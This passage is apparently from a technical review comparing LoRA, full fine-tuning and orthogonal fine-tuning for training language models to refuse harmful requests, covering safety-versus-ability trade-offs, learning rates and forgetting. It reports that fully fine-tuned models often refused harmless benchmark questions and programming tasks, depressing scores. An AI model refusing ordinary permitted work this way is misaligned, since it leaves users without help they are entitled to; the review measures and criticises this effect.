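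The formula does not limit the size of the update either. The update cannot be larger than (α/r) times the product of the sizes of B and A, but training changes B and A, and this limit grows with them. Nair and Tao (2026), in *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, argue that the limit keeps a model trained with LoRA near its starting point. But when Mou and colleagues measured the updates from refusal training, LoRA's were larger than those of full training in most layers.

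B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. A starts at random values, and changes to A matter little until B has grown. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) explains why dividing BA by r makes early training nearly independent of rank. BA is the sum of r rank-one terms, and the first training step changes each of them by the same expected amount. Dividing by r averages these changes, so the expected size of the result does not depend on r. Rank starts to matter later, when a small adapter reaches the limit of what it can learn from the data.

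### Refusal training on reasoning models

In a study first released in July 2025, Xue and Mirzasoleiman used three reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training two Qwen models (7 and 14 billion parameters) and a Llama model (8 billion) on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They trained each on DirectRefusal, the dataset that had caused the largest safety tax in Huang and colleagues' experiments. They ran full training for five passes over the data and LoRA for ten, and tested the model after every pass. By default, the adapters had rank one and were only in the feed-forward blocks.

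Full training made the models safe but much worse at competition mathematics, science questions and programming. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a little on programming and the Llama model a little on mathematics, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly. The safety tests used direct harmful requests, not jailbreaks, so these results don't show whether a rank-one edit resists an attacker.

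Some of the performance loss that LoRA avoided probably came from models refusing ordinary tasks. Standard programming tests begin the model's answer with a phrase such as "Below is a Python script". Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this opening, partly because it forced the fully fine-tuned models to write code when they would often have refused. Without it, a model that refuses a programming problem scores zero on it, even if it could have solved it.

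Rank one was enough for the model to learn to refuse, even though the unrestricted updates had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For singular values of 2, 1 and 1, it is (4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. Full training therefore changed the model in many directions that it did not need for refusal. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that these extra changes damaged reasoning, but the comparison does not isolate their effect, because the two kinds of training also differed in how much they changed the model.

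A single direction may have been enough partly because the training data contained little information. Every DirectRefusal answer contains the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. Thinking Machines Lab makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning, where rank-one adapters matched full training on mathematics. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supplies at most 320,000 bits if each attempt is marked only right or wrong, while a rank-one adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. Refusals that vary with the details of the request could need a higher rank.

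### Which matrices and layers to adapt

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested where to place adapters on the 14-billion-parameter model. Adapting the attention matrices as well as the feed-forward blocks made little difference to the balance between safety and reasoning. Within a feed-forward block, two matrices, the gate projection and the up projection, each turn the input into a longer list of numbers. The block passes the gate's list through a simple function and multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A third matrix, the down projection, then returns the result to the original length. Adapting only the up projection worked about as well as adapting all three matrices, and better on the two programming tests. Adapting only the gate projection or only the down projection worked less well. Xue and Mirzasoleiman do not explain these differences.

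They then put rank-one adapters on the up projections of 16 of the model's 48 layers. Layers 17 to 32 gave a better balance than layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40. This middle block matched adapters in all 48 layers on mathematics and science and did slightly worse on programming. The middle and late blocks share layers 25 to 32, so those eight layers alone are not enough to explain the middle block's advantage.

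Thinking Machines Lab also found that adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones helps little. However, its experiments measured how well models learned a new task, not what they forgot. On Llama 3.1 8B, attention adapters of rank 256 learned less well than feed-forward adapters of rank 128, even though both had about 250 million trainable parameters. The original LoRA paper recommended adapting only the attention matrices, so comparisons that follow this advice may underestimate what LoRA can learn.

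Even if an adapter works well in one location, the model may also be able to learn to refuse, or to stop refusing, elsewhere. When Lee and colleagues froze the layers where harmful training had removed refusals, training removed refusals through other layers instead. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used ablations to rank locations for only one model and one set of refusals.

### A theorem about excess rank

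To explain why LoRA spares reasoning, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a model simple enough to solve exactly, a single matrix W that turns inputs into outputs. They start W at Θ_base, the correct matrix for a base task such as reasoning, and then train it only on a second task, such as safety, whose correct matrix is Θ_ft. The two tasks depend on orthogonal sets of input directions. The safety inputs also contain weak random noise in all the other directions, including those the base task uses, but this noise does not affect the correct safety output.

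When full training runs until the safety loss reaches its minimum, it learns Θ_ft perfectly and erases Θ_base. The base weights turn noise in the safety inputs into small errors, so removing them lowers the safety loss slightly. No term in that loss protects the base task.

LoRA can change only r directions. Under a further assumption, that the safety signal is strong enough relative to the noise, it first uses as many as it needs to learn the safety task. It then uses any that remain to erase the strongest directions of the base task. If Δ is the number left over, the theorem states that

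base-task loss ≤ C × Δ / intdim(Θ_base) + a term that vanishes as the noise shrinks.

Here C is the loss of a model that has forgotten the base task completely, and intdim, the intrinsic dimension, is the stable rank.

For example, suppose safety needs one direction and the base task uses ten equally strong ones. A rank-one adapter has no spare directions, so the base task is preserved. A rank-three adapter has two, which erase two of the ten and raise the base loss to about 0.2C. If the base task used 100 equal directions, the same two spare directions would add only 0.02C. The base task is more fragile when its directions differ in strength. With two directions of strengths 3 and 1, the intrinsic dimension is 10/9, and a single spare direction can add 0.9C to the loss.

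If the rank is too low, the adapter cannot learn the safety task well. Another of their theorems gives a lower bound of C(1 − r/intdim(Θ_ft)) on the safety loss for an adapter of rank r, so a rank-one adapter cannot remove more than a tenth of the loss on a safety task of intrinsic dimension ten. LoRA should therefore work best when the safety task is simple and the base task, the ability to be preserved, is complex. In simulations with a safety task of intrinsic dimension 1.2, no rank worked for both tasks when the base task's intrinsic dimension was also 1.2. A narrow range of ranks worked when the base task's dimension was 15.5, and a wide range worked when it was 118.5.

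The theorem assumes that safety and the base task use orthogonal directions, so it cannot explain why those directions would be orthogonal in a real model. It also assumes that training continues until the loss stops falling, which exaggerates the harm of full training. If the signal in the safety inputs is ten times as strong as the noise, gradient descent learns the safety task 100 times faster than it erases the base task, because the speed is proportional to the square of the strength. By the time the safety error has fallen to 1 percent of its starting value, the base weights have shrunk by only about 4.5 percent, and the base loss is about 0.002C. In this model, stopping early protects the base task about as well as limiting the rank.

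Tests on real models do not clearly support the prediction about rank. On the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, rank one gave the best balance on mathematics and nearly the best on science, as the theorem suggests. Mou and colleagues, however, found that very low ranks reduced general ability slightly more than higher ranks did, and that very high ranks slightly weakened the safety gain. The best rank they found for a 14-billion-parameter instruction model was 16.

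### Safety-only training on instruction models

In October 2025, Mou and colleagues reported similar success with ordinary instruction-following models. They trained the models on about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with refusals written by GPT-4, and added no general data. The table shows only supervised fine-tuning. Jailbreak success is the percentage of WildJailbreak prompts that drew an unsafe answer, and MATH-500 is a mathematics test.

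| Model | Weights trained | Jailbreak success | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None (original) | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | All | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None (original) | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | All | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| | LoRA | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 |
| Mistral 7B | None (original) | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 |
| | All | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 |
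| | LoRA | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None (original) | 29.6 | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| | All | 0.1 | 45.2 | 59.4 |
| | LoRA | 6.1 | 73.3 | 71.0 |

LoRA kept nearly all of the general ability in each case, but left most of the models somewhat easier to jailbreak than full training did. The best result was for Llama, which was almost as safe with LoRA as with full training.

Full training sharply lowered MMLU scores mostly by making the models refuse questions, not by removing knowledge, so LoRA's 44-point advantage on MMLU mainly reflects fewer refusals. The questions have four options, so a model that guessed would score about 25 percent, but Llama scored 9.3. Mou and colleagues count an answer only if it begins with the correct letter, so refusals are scored as wrong, and they saw in the outputs that the fully trained models often refused harmless questions. Llama's score on a programming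 test fell only from 68.6 to 66.3, which also suggests that it kept most of its ability.

LoRA helped less with DPO, where it mostly weakened both the benefits and the side effects. On Qwen2.5-7B, jailbreak success was 29.4 percent with LoRA and 16.0 percent with full DPO, while the mathematics score was 71.6 with LoRA and 66.4 with full DPO. On Mistral, full DPO removed nearly all unsafe answers but cut MMLU to 0.2 percent, while LoRA kept MMLU at 55.1 percent and left jailbreak success at 40.0 percent.

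### Mixed data and successive patches

Mou and colleagues also tested how the choice of general data mixed into safety training affects the results. They combined the safety examples with one of three general datasets and trained all the weights. LIMA gave the greatest safety and the greatest loss of ability, and OpenOrca gave the least of both. The datasets also differed in size, since LIMA has only about 1,000 examples and they drew 10,000 from each of the others. Increasing the OpenOrca data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples preserved more ability but weakened the safety training.

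LoRA did better than a mixture with 12,000 OpenOrca examples. On Qwen2.5-7B, the mixture had a jailbreak success rate of 16.3 percent and a mathematics score of 61.4, and LoRA did better on both without any general data. On Llama, the mixture beat LoRA on MMLU but scored lower on mathematics and resisted far fewer jailbreaks.

Developers often find new jailbreaks after a model's release and train it again to resist them. To simulate this, Mou and colleagues split 15 kinds of jailbreak across three rounds and trained a new LoRA patch in each round. Jailbreak success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 40.1 percent to 32.6, 21.7 and then 14.6 percent, and its mathematics score fell by one point. On Llama, jailbreak success fell from 18.3 to 1.5 percent and the MMLU score fell by less than a point. After full training over the same rounds, jailbreak success was 21.4 percent on Qwen and 8.7 percent on Llama,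 and Llama's MMLU score had fallen by almost ten points.

The comparison also favours LoRA because the patches used supervised fine-tuning while the full training used DPO, which gave weaker protection in some of the single-round tests. Training in rounds was less effective on Qwen, where a single LoRA run on all the safety data reduced jailbreak success to 7.8 percent, about half the level after three patches. The jailbreaks were fixed in advance, whereas real attackers can adapt to each patch.

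### Does orthogonality explain the result?

Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA works because it places the safety edit in directions that the original model hardly uses. They apply singular value decomposition to each original weight matrix and to its update, and keep the eight main input directions of each. They then measure how closely any direction from one set lines up with any from the other, on a scale from 0 for a right angle to 1 for the same direction. Even in the matrices with the most overlap, the value was typically below 0.1 for LoRA, while it was generally above 0.4 for full training.

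An overlap below 0.1 is close to what chance would give. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have an overlap of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Comparing eight directions with eight gives 64 overlaps, the largest of which would be about 0.04 by chance. Across the model's more than 200 such matrices, the largest would be about 0.06. LoRA's updates therefore seem unrelated to the main directions of the weights, which is weaker evidence than if they avoided those directions.

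LoRA's random initialization could produce this result by itself. An adapter responds only to input directions that are combinations of the rows of A, which are random at the start. If training is short or makes only small updates, A stays close to its starting values, and its overlap with any fixed set of eight directions stays near chance, whatever the adapter has learned.

The eight directions are also a small part of each matrix, so an update orthogonal to all eight can still use the other 4,088, and ordinary behaviour depends on many of those too. The null-space condition is more relevant because it concerns the inputs that ordinary text produces. An adapter harms ordinary behaviour if those inputs have a large component along the rows of A, even if those rows are orthogonal to the main directions of W.

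Earlier work suggests that orthogonality does not protect against forgetting. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) describes "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in the trained weights that are nearly orthogonal to all the original ones. Models with more of them forgot more, and shrinking them after training reduced forgetting without hurting performance on the new task.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried enforcing orthogonality directly. They took a finished adapter and removed every component along the 64 main input and output directions of the original weights. This weakened safety, so they enlarged what remained by up to 25 percent. The balance between safety and ability improved slightly on mathematics, science and one programming test, but got slightly worse on another programming test. Penalizing overlap during training made no significant difference. These small effects give the explanation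 little support, but they do not rule it out, because LoRA had left little damage to repair.

Mou and colleagues' measurements of the model's internal states are better evidence. Compared with full training, LoRA changed these states less on ordinary prompts and more on jailbreaks, despite its larger weight changes. The adapters they trained on finance and programming data overlapped more with the original weights than the safety adapter did, and they did more damage. Since all three adapters used LoRA, low rank alone cannot explain the difference. It must also depend on something about learning to refuse, or about how far each training run moved the matrix A.

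### Where LoRA did worse than full training

Sun and colleagues included LoRA as a baseline for OGPSA, their gradient projection method. The table compares LoRA with full training without projection on StrongReject (jailbreak resistance) and IFEval (instruction following). Higher scores are better on both.

| Model and training | StrongReject, all weights | StrongReject, LoRA | IFEval, all weights | IFEval, LoRA |
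|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 44.8 | | 64.3 | |
| Supervised | 90.5 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 51.4 |
| DPO | 63.6 | 69.0 | 63.2 | 61.6 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 95.5 | 100.0 | 51.9 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 56.6 | | 67.3 | |
| Supervised | 97.3 | 96.6 | 57.1 | 51.2 |
| DPO | 97.7 | 87.4 | 41.2 | 59.0 |
| Supervised, then DPO | 99.9 | 99.9 | 43.3 | 16.8 |

LoRA preserved less instruction following than full training in five of the six comparisons. After both stages, Qwen's IFEval score was less than half its original level. Llama's score on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice science test, fell to 10.3 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. As with Mou and colleagues' fully trained models, the low score suggests that the model often refused or failed to choose an option.

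In most of these cases, LoRA seems to have pushed the model further along the same trade-off. Qwen with LoRA scored 95.5 on StrongReject and 51.4 on IFEval after supervised training alone. With all parameters trained, Qwen reached nearly the same scores, 95.5 and 51.9, only after both stages. For Llama with DPO, LoRA pushed the model less far, leaving it less safe but better at following instructions. Supervised training on Llama does not fit this pattern, because LoRA scored slightly worse on both tests.

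### Learning rates

The same learning rate has different effects on an adapter and on the full weights, and the three safety studies set the two rates very differently.

| Study | Rate for all weights | Rate for LoRA | LoRA rate ÷ full rate | Ability kept with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | Much more than with full training |
| Mou and colleagues | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10 | More than with full training |
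| Sun and colleagues | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 100 | Usually less than with full training |

Thinking Machines Lab swept learning rates on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full training. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) found a ratio of about 8 when training a model to answer in German. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a ratio of about 33, with the best LoRA rate close to 10⁻³ for models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

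By these estimates, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained LoRA at least eight times less strongly than the full model, though they partly made up for this by giving LoRA twice as many passes over the data. Sun and colleagues trained LoRA about 3 to 12 times more strongly than the full model. Mou and colleagues used a ratio of learning rates close to the lower estimates. LoRA's apparent advantage shrinks and then reverses as its learning rate rises relative to the full model's, as it would if the strength of training mattered more than the rank.

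Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* warns that people often mistakenly keep the same learning rate when they switch from full training to LoRA, although this can look like a fair way to compare the two. Mou and colleagues chose a different rate for each method after finding that full training caused a lot of forgetting at high rates and that learning was slow with LoRA at low ones.

LoRA may also be more sensitive to a learning rate that is too high. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) trained a classifier to recognize unsafe prompts. The best rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for full training. At four times these rates, LoRA lost 3.4 points of accuracy and full training lost 0.2.

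The learning rate does not explain every result, because Sun and colleagues used the same high ratio for DPO on Llama and LoRA still did less damage than full training. The best rate for learning a new task also may not be the rate at which two methods forget equally. A direct test would use both methods to train models on the same refusals at a range of rates, then compare models that are equally safe.

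### Rank, data, objective and stopping point

Rank is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. Mou and colleagues found that changing it had only slight effects, and early training hardly depends on rank when the adapter has the usual 1/r scaling factor.

Differences in data could matter more. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 harmful requests, against 4,000 for Mou and colleagues, so each pass over the data trained the model on more refusals. They used refusals from GPT-4o-mini, whereas Mou and colleagues used refusals from GPT-4, and the prompts also differed. Xie and colleagues had a model reword its refusals before training and showed that the style of refusals can change the size of the safety tax even when training can change all the weights.

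Running DPO after supervised training probably made Sun and colleagues' result much worse. LoRA lowered Qwen's IFEval score by 13 points with supervised training alone, 3 with DPO alone, and 35 with supervised training followed by DPO. DPO's reference model is normally the model from the start of the DPO stage, so the loss begins at log 2 even if the model already refuses nearly everything, and training continues to make refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. On Qwen, the DPO stage raised StrongReject from 95.5 to 100 and lowered IFEval by another 22 points.

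A developer who tested the model between stages could have stopped after the first. Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured safety and reasoning after every pass, so their plots show the best balance each method reached. Sun and colleagues' main table compares models at the end of a fixed schedule, so a method that learns faster trains for longer after the model is safe, which can do more damage.

### The failure on a small instruction model

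Xue and Mirzasoleiman report one case where LoRA failed. When they used it to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct to refuse, it no longer gave a good balance between safety and performance on three short language-understanding tests. They explain this with their theorem, arguing that following instructions is simpler than reasoning and so has a lower intrinsic dimension.

Mou and colleagues' success with instruction models of 7 to 14 billion parameters makes that account less convincing. LoRA preserved general conversation as well as mathematics and knowledge, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 7.65 out of 10 on conversation before training and 7.64 after. Sun and colleagues found large IFEval losses, which fit the theorem better, but they used a much higher learning rate. Neither Xue and Mirzasoleiman nor Mou and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of instruction following or reasoning in a real model,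 so its role remains a guess.

LoRA's failure on the 1.5-billion-parameter model probably had a more specific cause than the model's small size, since LoRA helped smaller models most in tests of mathematics training. Nair and Tao fine-tuned five models with 135 million to 2 billion parameters on 10,000 mathematics problems, using a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA as for full training. Full training lowered the 360-million-parameter model's score on similar problems from 11.5 to 9.2 percent, while LoRA raised it to 14.8 percent. The 2-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher with full training (24.2 percent) than with LoRA (22.1 percent).

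### Forgetting outside safety training

Studies of other tasks also disagree, and the learning rate explains a good part of that disagreement. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B at many learning rates and saved models throughout training. LoRA forgot less when they compared only the runs that had learned the new task best, as earlier work had found. But when they compared all the saved models, every GPT-2 model trained with LoRA had a counterpart trained with full fine-tuning that forgot less and learned at least as much. Llama 2 7B showed the same pattern. Full fine-tuning achieved this when it used the same optimizer as pretraining, often at a lower learning rate. Higher LoRA ranks also balanced learning and forgetting better than lower ones, the opposite of what Xue and Mirzasoleiman found for refusals.

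*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) also trained Llama 2 7B on mathematics and swept the learning rate, but found that LoRA preserved common-sense reasoning better than full training. The two findings are compatible if this study compared one selected run per method, because Liu and colleagues got the same result when they compared runs that way.

Results still conflict when LoRA and full training are compared at equal levels of learning. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA forgot less than full training at an equal fit to the new task, but could forget more at high learning rates. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B new facts and found no consistent difference. On a set of medical questions, full training learned 191 new answers and forgot 264 old ones, while LoRA learned 193 and forgot 286. On a science test, both learned 104, but LoRA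 forgot 79 and full training forgot 88. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found similar forgetting with both methods, and suggests that LoRA's advantage may appear only when the new task is very different from what the model already does.

Sometimes LoRA forgets less partly because it learns less. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older language model, on a series of tasks. Forgetting averaged 19.9 percent with full training and 0.6 percent with LoRA, but average accuracy at the end was still higher with full training, at 64.5 percent compared with 59.5 percent for LoRA.

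Plain LoRA is a strong choice among adapters for limiting forgetting. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared six methods and found that LoRA caused the least forgetting in 9 of 12 settings. In one of the other three, which used a small adapter on a Qwen model, LoRA caused the most forgetting, after the selection procedure had picked an unusually high learning rate.

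Developers can also combine LoRA with a safeguard that protects particular abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) adds a penalty to LoRA training, estimated from samples of the tasks to be preserved. The penalty improved the balance between learning and forgetting, and samples from more datasets reduced forgetting further. LoRA alone needs no reference data, which is one of its main attractions for safety work. The penalty gives up that advantage but lets developers specify which abilities to protect, which a limit on rank cannot do.

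## Orthogonal fine-tuning: rotating weights instead of adding to them

The word "orthogonal" has three meanings in work on safety edits. In gradient projection, it describes a training gradient at a right angle to a protected subspace. OGPSA uses this kind of projection, as does the method in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), which projects gradients away from a refusal subspace to limit how much training raises the model's general preference for refusing. Mou and colleagues use the word for a LoRA update whose main directions barely overlap with those of the original weights. In orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT), it describes a matrix R that multiplies the weights and satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying by R rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, but the resulting update, RW − W, need not be orthogonal to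 anything the model uses.

### How OFT trains a rotation

Papers on OFT usually write a layer's output as Wᵀx instead of Wx, so that each column of W holds the incoming weights of one neuron. OFT freezes W and multiplies it by a rotation R to get RW, which rotates every neuron's weight vector in the same way. The output becomes Wᵀ(Rᵀx), which is equivalent to keeping the original weights and rotating the input in the opposite direction.

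Ordinary training steps on the entries of R would soon stop it from being orthogonal. OFT therefore trains a skew-symmetric matrix Q, in which each entry is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal, and computes R with the Cayley transform:

R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹.

Transposing Q flips its sign, so RᵀR = (I + Q)⁻¹(I − Q)(I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹. The two middle factors commute, so the product is I. In two dimensions, Q = [0, −q; q, 0] has one adjustable number, and R rotates by an angle of 2 arctan q, which is 11.4 degrees for q = 0.1 and 90 degrees for q = 1. Training starts at Q = 0, where R = I and the weights are unchanged.

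A full rotation of a 4,096-dimensional space has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers. To reduce that number, OFT divides the coordinates into blocks and rotates each block separately. Blocks of 32 give 128 small rotations with 496 adjustable numbers each. The total is 63,488, close to the 65,536 in a rank-eight LoRA adapter for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. LoRA saves parameters by limiting the rank of the update, while a block rotation can change the weights in every direction but cannot mix coordinates from different blocks.

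### What a rotation preserves

The entries of WᵀW are the inner products between neurons. After OFT, this matrix becomes WᵀRᵀRW, which equals WᵀW, so every neuron keeps its length and its angle to every other neuron. The singular values also stay the same, because if W = UΣVᵀ, then RW = (RU)ΣVᵀ, and the columns of RU are still perpendicular unit vectors.

None of this preserves the layer's behaviour. Suppose a layer has two neurons with weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), so the input (1, 0) gives the output (2, 0). A 90-degree rotation turns the weight vectors into (0, 2) and (−1, 0), and the same input now gives (0, −1). The singular values are still 2 and 1, but every input except zero gives a different output.

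Rotating a vector by an angle θ moves it by 2 sin(θ/2) times its length, which is 1.7 percent at 1 degree, 17 percent at 10 degrees, 100 percent at 60 degrees and 141 percent at 90 degrees. In higher dimensions, R can turn different planes by different angles, and the largest angle limits the relative change in the weights. OFT therefore keeps a model close to its starting weights only while the angles are small. Their size depends on the learning rate and the length of training.

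Even a small rotation can change the output considerably when some neurons have much larger weight vectors than others. With weight vectors (100, 0) and (0, 1), the input (0, 1) gives the output (0, 1). After both vectors are rotated by one degree, the same input gives about (1.75, 1), so the change is larger than the original output. If ordinary text produced this input, a null-space method would rule out the change, but OFT would allow it because it uses no information about which inputs matter.

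Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, found a similar effect when they altered the matrices that feed the text prompt into an image generator. Halving all the weights hardly affected pictures of a cat, but a small rotation shared by all the neurons in a layer clearly changed what the pictures showed, even though it preserved the angles between neurons. Rotating each neuron separately, which changes those angles, made the images much worse overall, so the angles seem to matter for general quality.

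### Faster and narrower versions

The original OFT computed RW at every training step, which for n neurons with d inputs each takes on the order of nd² multiplications. In *Orthogonal Finetuning Made Scalable* (June 2025), Qiu, Liu and colleagues introduced OFTv2, which rotates the input first and then multiplies it by the frozen weights, taking on the order of nd + d² multiplications per input. They report up to tenfold faster training, and in their test on Qwen2.5-7B, OFTv2 was three times as fast as the original and used a third of the memory. These counts imply a larger gain, but they cover a single input, and the original method could compute RW once and use it for every token in a training step. OFTv2 was still somewhat slower than LoRA, taking 15 minutes 10 seconds to train Llama 2 7B on mathematics, compared with 12 minutes 10 seconds for LoRA.

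OFTv2 also replaces the matrix inverse in the Cayley transform with the first few terms of the series I + Q + Q² + …, which makes R only approximately orthogonal. In two dimensions, stopping at Q³ shrinks every vector by 0.01 percent when q is 0.1 and by 6 percent when q is 0.5, which corresponds to a rotation of 53 degrees. Qiu and colleagues found that approximate orthogonality works well in practice, which suggests that OFT's benefits do not depend on preserving the geometry exactly.

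*Efficient Orthogonal Fine-Tuning with Principal Subspace Adaptation* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PSOFT, which rotates only within the principal subspace, the directions in which the original weights are strongest. A rotation of a 64-dimensional subspace has only 2,016 adjustable numbers. Wu and colleagues give a condition that strictly preserves the geometry of this subspace, but they also add trainable vectors that gradually relax this condition so that the model can adapt further. They tested PSOFT on 35 language and vision tasks and found it efficient. Restricting a safety edit to this subspace is risky because the strongest directions of the weights may also be important for ordinary tasks.

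### Learning and forgetting in PEFT-Arena

The most detailed evidence on OFT and forgetting comes from Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PEFT-Arena*, a benchmark that measures what a model learns and what it loses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.2 3B on 50,000 mathematics problems or 23,000 medical questions, with four passes over the data. The table gives their results for supervised training of Qwen. The general score averages IFEval (instruction following), Natural Questions (short factual questions) and BBH (reasoning). KeepLoRA keeps updates out of the principal directions of the weights, while PiSSA is a form of LoRA that starts from those directions.

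| Method | Trainable parameters (millions) | Mathematics | General, after mathematics | Medicine | General, after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 35.3 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| All weights | 7,610 | 50.6 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 34.4 |
| OFT, blocks of 32 | 17.6 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 47.9 | 36.1 |
| KeepLoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 | 40.5 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.1 |
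| PiSSA, rank 8 | 20.2 | 44.5 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 18.1 |
| OFT, blocks of 64 | 35.7 | 46.2 | 36.0 | 49.5 | 39.1 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.4 | 44.9 | 34.9 | 47.9 | 34.9 |
| OFT, blocks of 128 | 71.9 | 47.8 | 37.0 | 52.4 | 36.9 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 80.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 35.5 |

On both subjects, OFT with blocks of 32 learned more and forgot less than LoRA of similar size. Its advantage in forgetting less was much smaller with larger blocks, and after mathematics training the largest LoRA adapter kept slightly more general ability than the largest OFT adapter.

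Much of the variation comes from one test, Natural Questions. Going from blocks of 32 to blocks of 64 lowered the general score after mathematics training by eight points. About seven of these came from Natural Questions, where accuracy fell from 24.7 to 2.8 percent, then rose to 7.8 percent with blocks of 128. Models trained on long worked solutions may simply stop giving short answers in the expected form, which would explain these jumps better than lost knowledge would. About half of OFT's five-point lead over LoRA at the smallest size also comes from this test, and most of the rest comes from instruction following. Huang, Peng and colleagues ran each configuration only once.

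OFT did not prevent forgetting on Llama. Training on mathematics with blocks of 32 raised the mathematics score from 27.8 to 30.6 but lowered the general score from 53.0 to 40.7. Medical training lowered the general score by about as much and slightly lowered the medical score. LoRA did worse on all of these measures. However, (IA)³, which trains only scaling factors, reached 29.7 in mathematics and kept a general score of 45.7, so rotation was not clearly the best constraint for this model.

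All the adapters used the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁴, in supervised training. The same rate can affect Q and LoRA's matrices very differently, so part of OFT's advantage could come from the rate suiting it better.

The internal measurements help explain how a rotation can change a layer a lot without causing proportionate forgetting. On ordinary questions, the squared change in one matrix's output was about six times as large with OFT as with LoRA, yet OFT caused less forgetting. Huang, Peng and colleagues also measured how much each model's internal states differed from the original's after rotating one set to match the other as closely as possible. The remaining difference was 0.13 for OFT, 0.18 for LoRA and 0.16 for full training. Across 20 models, it had a correlation of 0.71 with forgetting. PiSSA probably strengthens this correlation, since it had by far the largest remaining difference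 and caused the most forgetting. Even so, changes in how examples relate to one another seem to predict forgetting better than how far the outputs move.

### Even rotations and local spikes

With reinforcement learning, the choice of constraint mattered much less. After GRPO training on mathematics, Qwen scored 47.6 with all weights trained, 47.9 with OFT and 46.9 with LoRA, and the general score rose by one or two points in every case. After medical training, the general score was 47.2 with OFT and 42.8 with LoRA, but Natural Questions accounts for all of the difference. Supervised training of all weights on mathematics had lowered the general score by 13 points, and the resulting mathematics score was only three points higher than with reinforcement learning.

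Huang, Peng and colleagues also measured how far OFT turned each singular vector of the weights. Reinforcement learning turned them fairly evenly, while supervised training turned a few vectors in certain layers by large angles. The same total rotation can do different amounts of local damage. Turning 100 planes by 1 degree each gives the same sum of squared angles as turning one plane by 10 degrees, but the 10-degree turn moves vectors in its plane by 17 percent of their length, while each 1-degree turn moves them by only 1.7 percent.

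They describe this pattern without testing its cause. A likely reason is that supervised answers come from another source and contain tokens to which the model assigns low probability. These tokens produce large errors, which can cause large changes in a few directions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so very improbable tokens are rarer. This explanation fits Xie and colleagues' finding that a model loses less reasoning ability when it first rewords its refusals. The learning rate for adapters was also 20 times lower in reinforcement learning, which would make all the rotations smaller.

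Supervised training also tended to change the weights more than necessary. Multiplying Q by a number below one reduces the rotation while keeping R orthogonal. When Huang, Peng and colleagues reduced the strength of OFT's rotations to 40 percent, the mathematics score rose from 46.9 to 48.1 and the general score from 44.4 to 47.5. They also found that later layers had rotated much more than early ones. Scaling every layer down to match the least rotated one gave a mathematics score of 47.8 and a general score of 46.9. A similar adjustment to LoRA raised its mathematics score from 42.5 to 44.9 and its general score from 39.2 to 43.1. Both methods were therefore somewhat overtrained in the original comparison, but OFT stayed ahead after the correction.

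Averaging Q matrices also avoids a problem with averaging rotated weights directly. The average of a 90-degree rotation to the left and one to the right is a matrix of zeros, which would erase the layer. Averaging their Q matrices instead gives no rotation. *Orthogonal Model Merging*, presented at ICML 2026, uses this approach to combine models trained for different tasks. For models trained without OFT, the method finds the rotation closest to each model's update, merges those rotations, and adds the remaining changes in the ordinary way.

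### Rotations in safety edits

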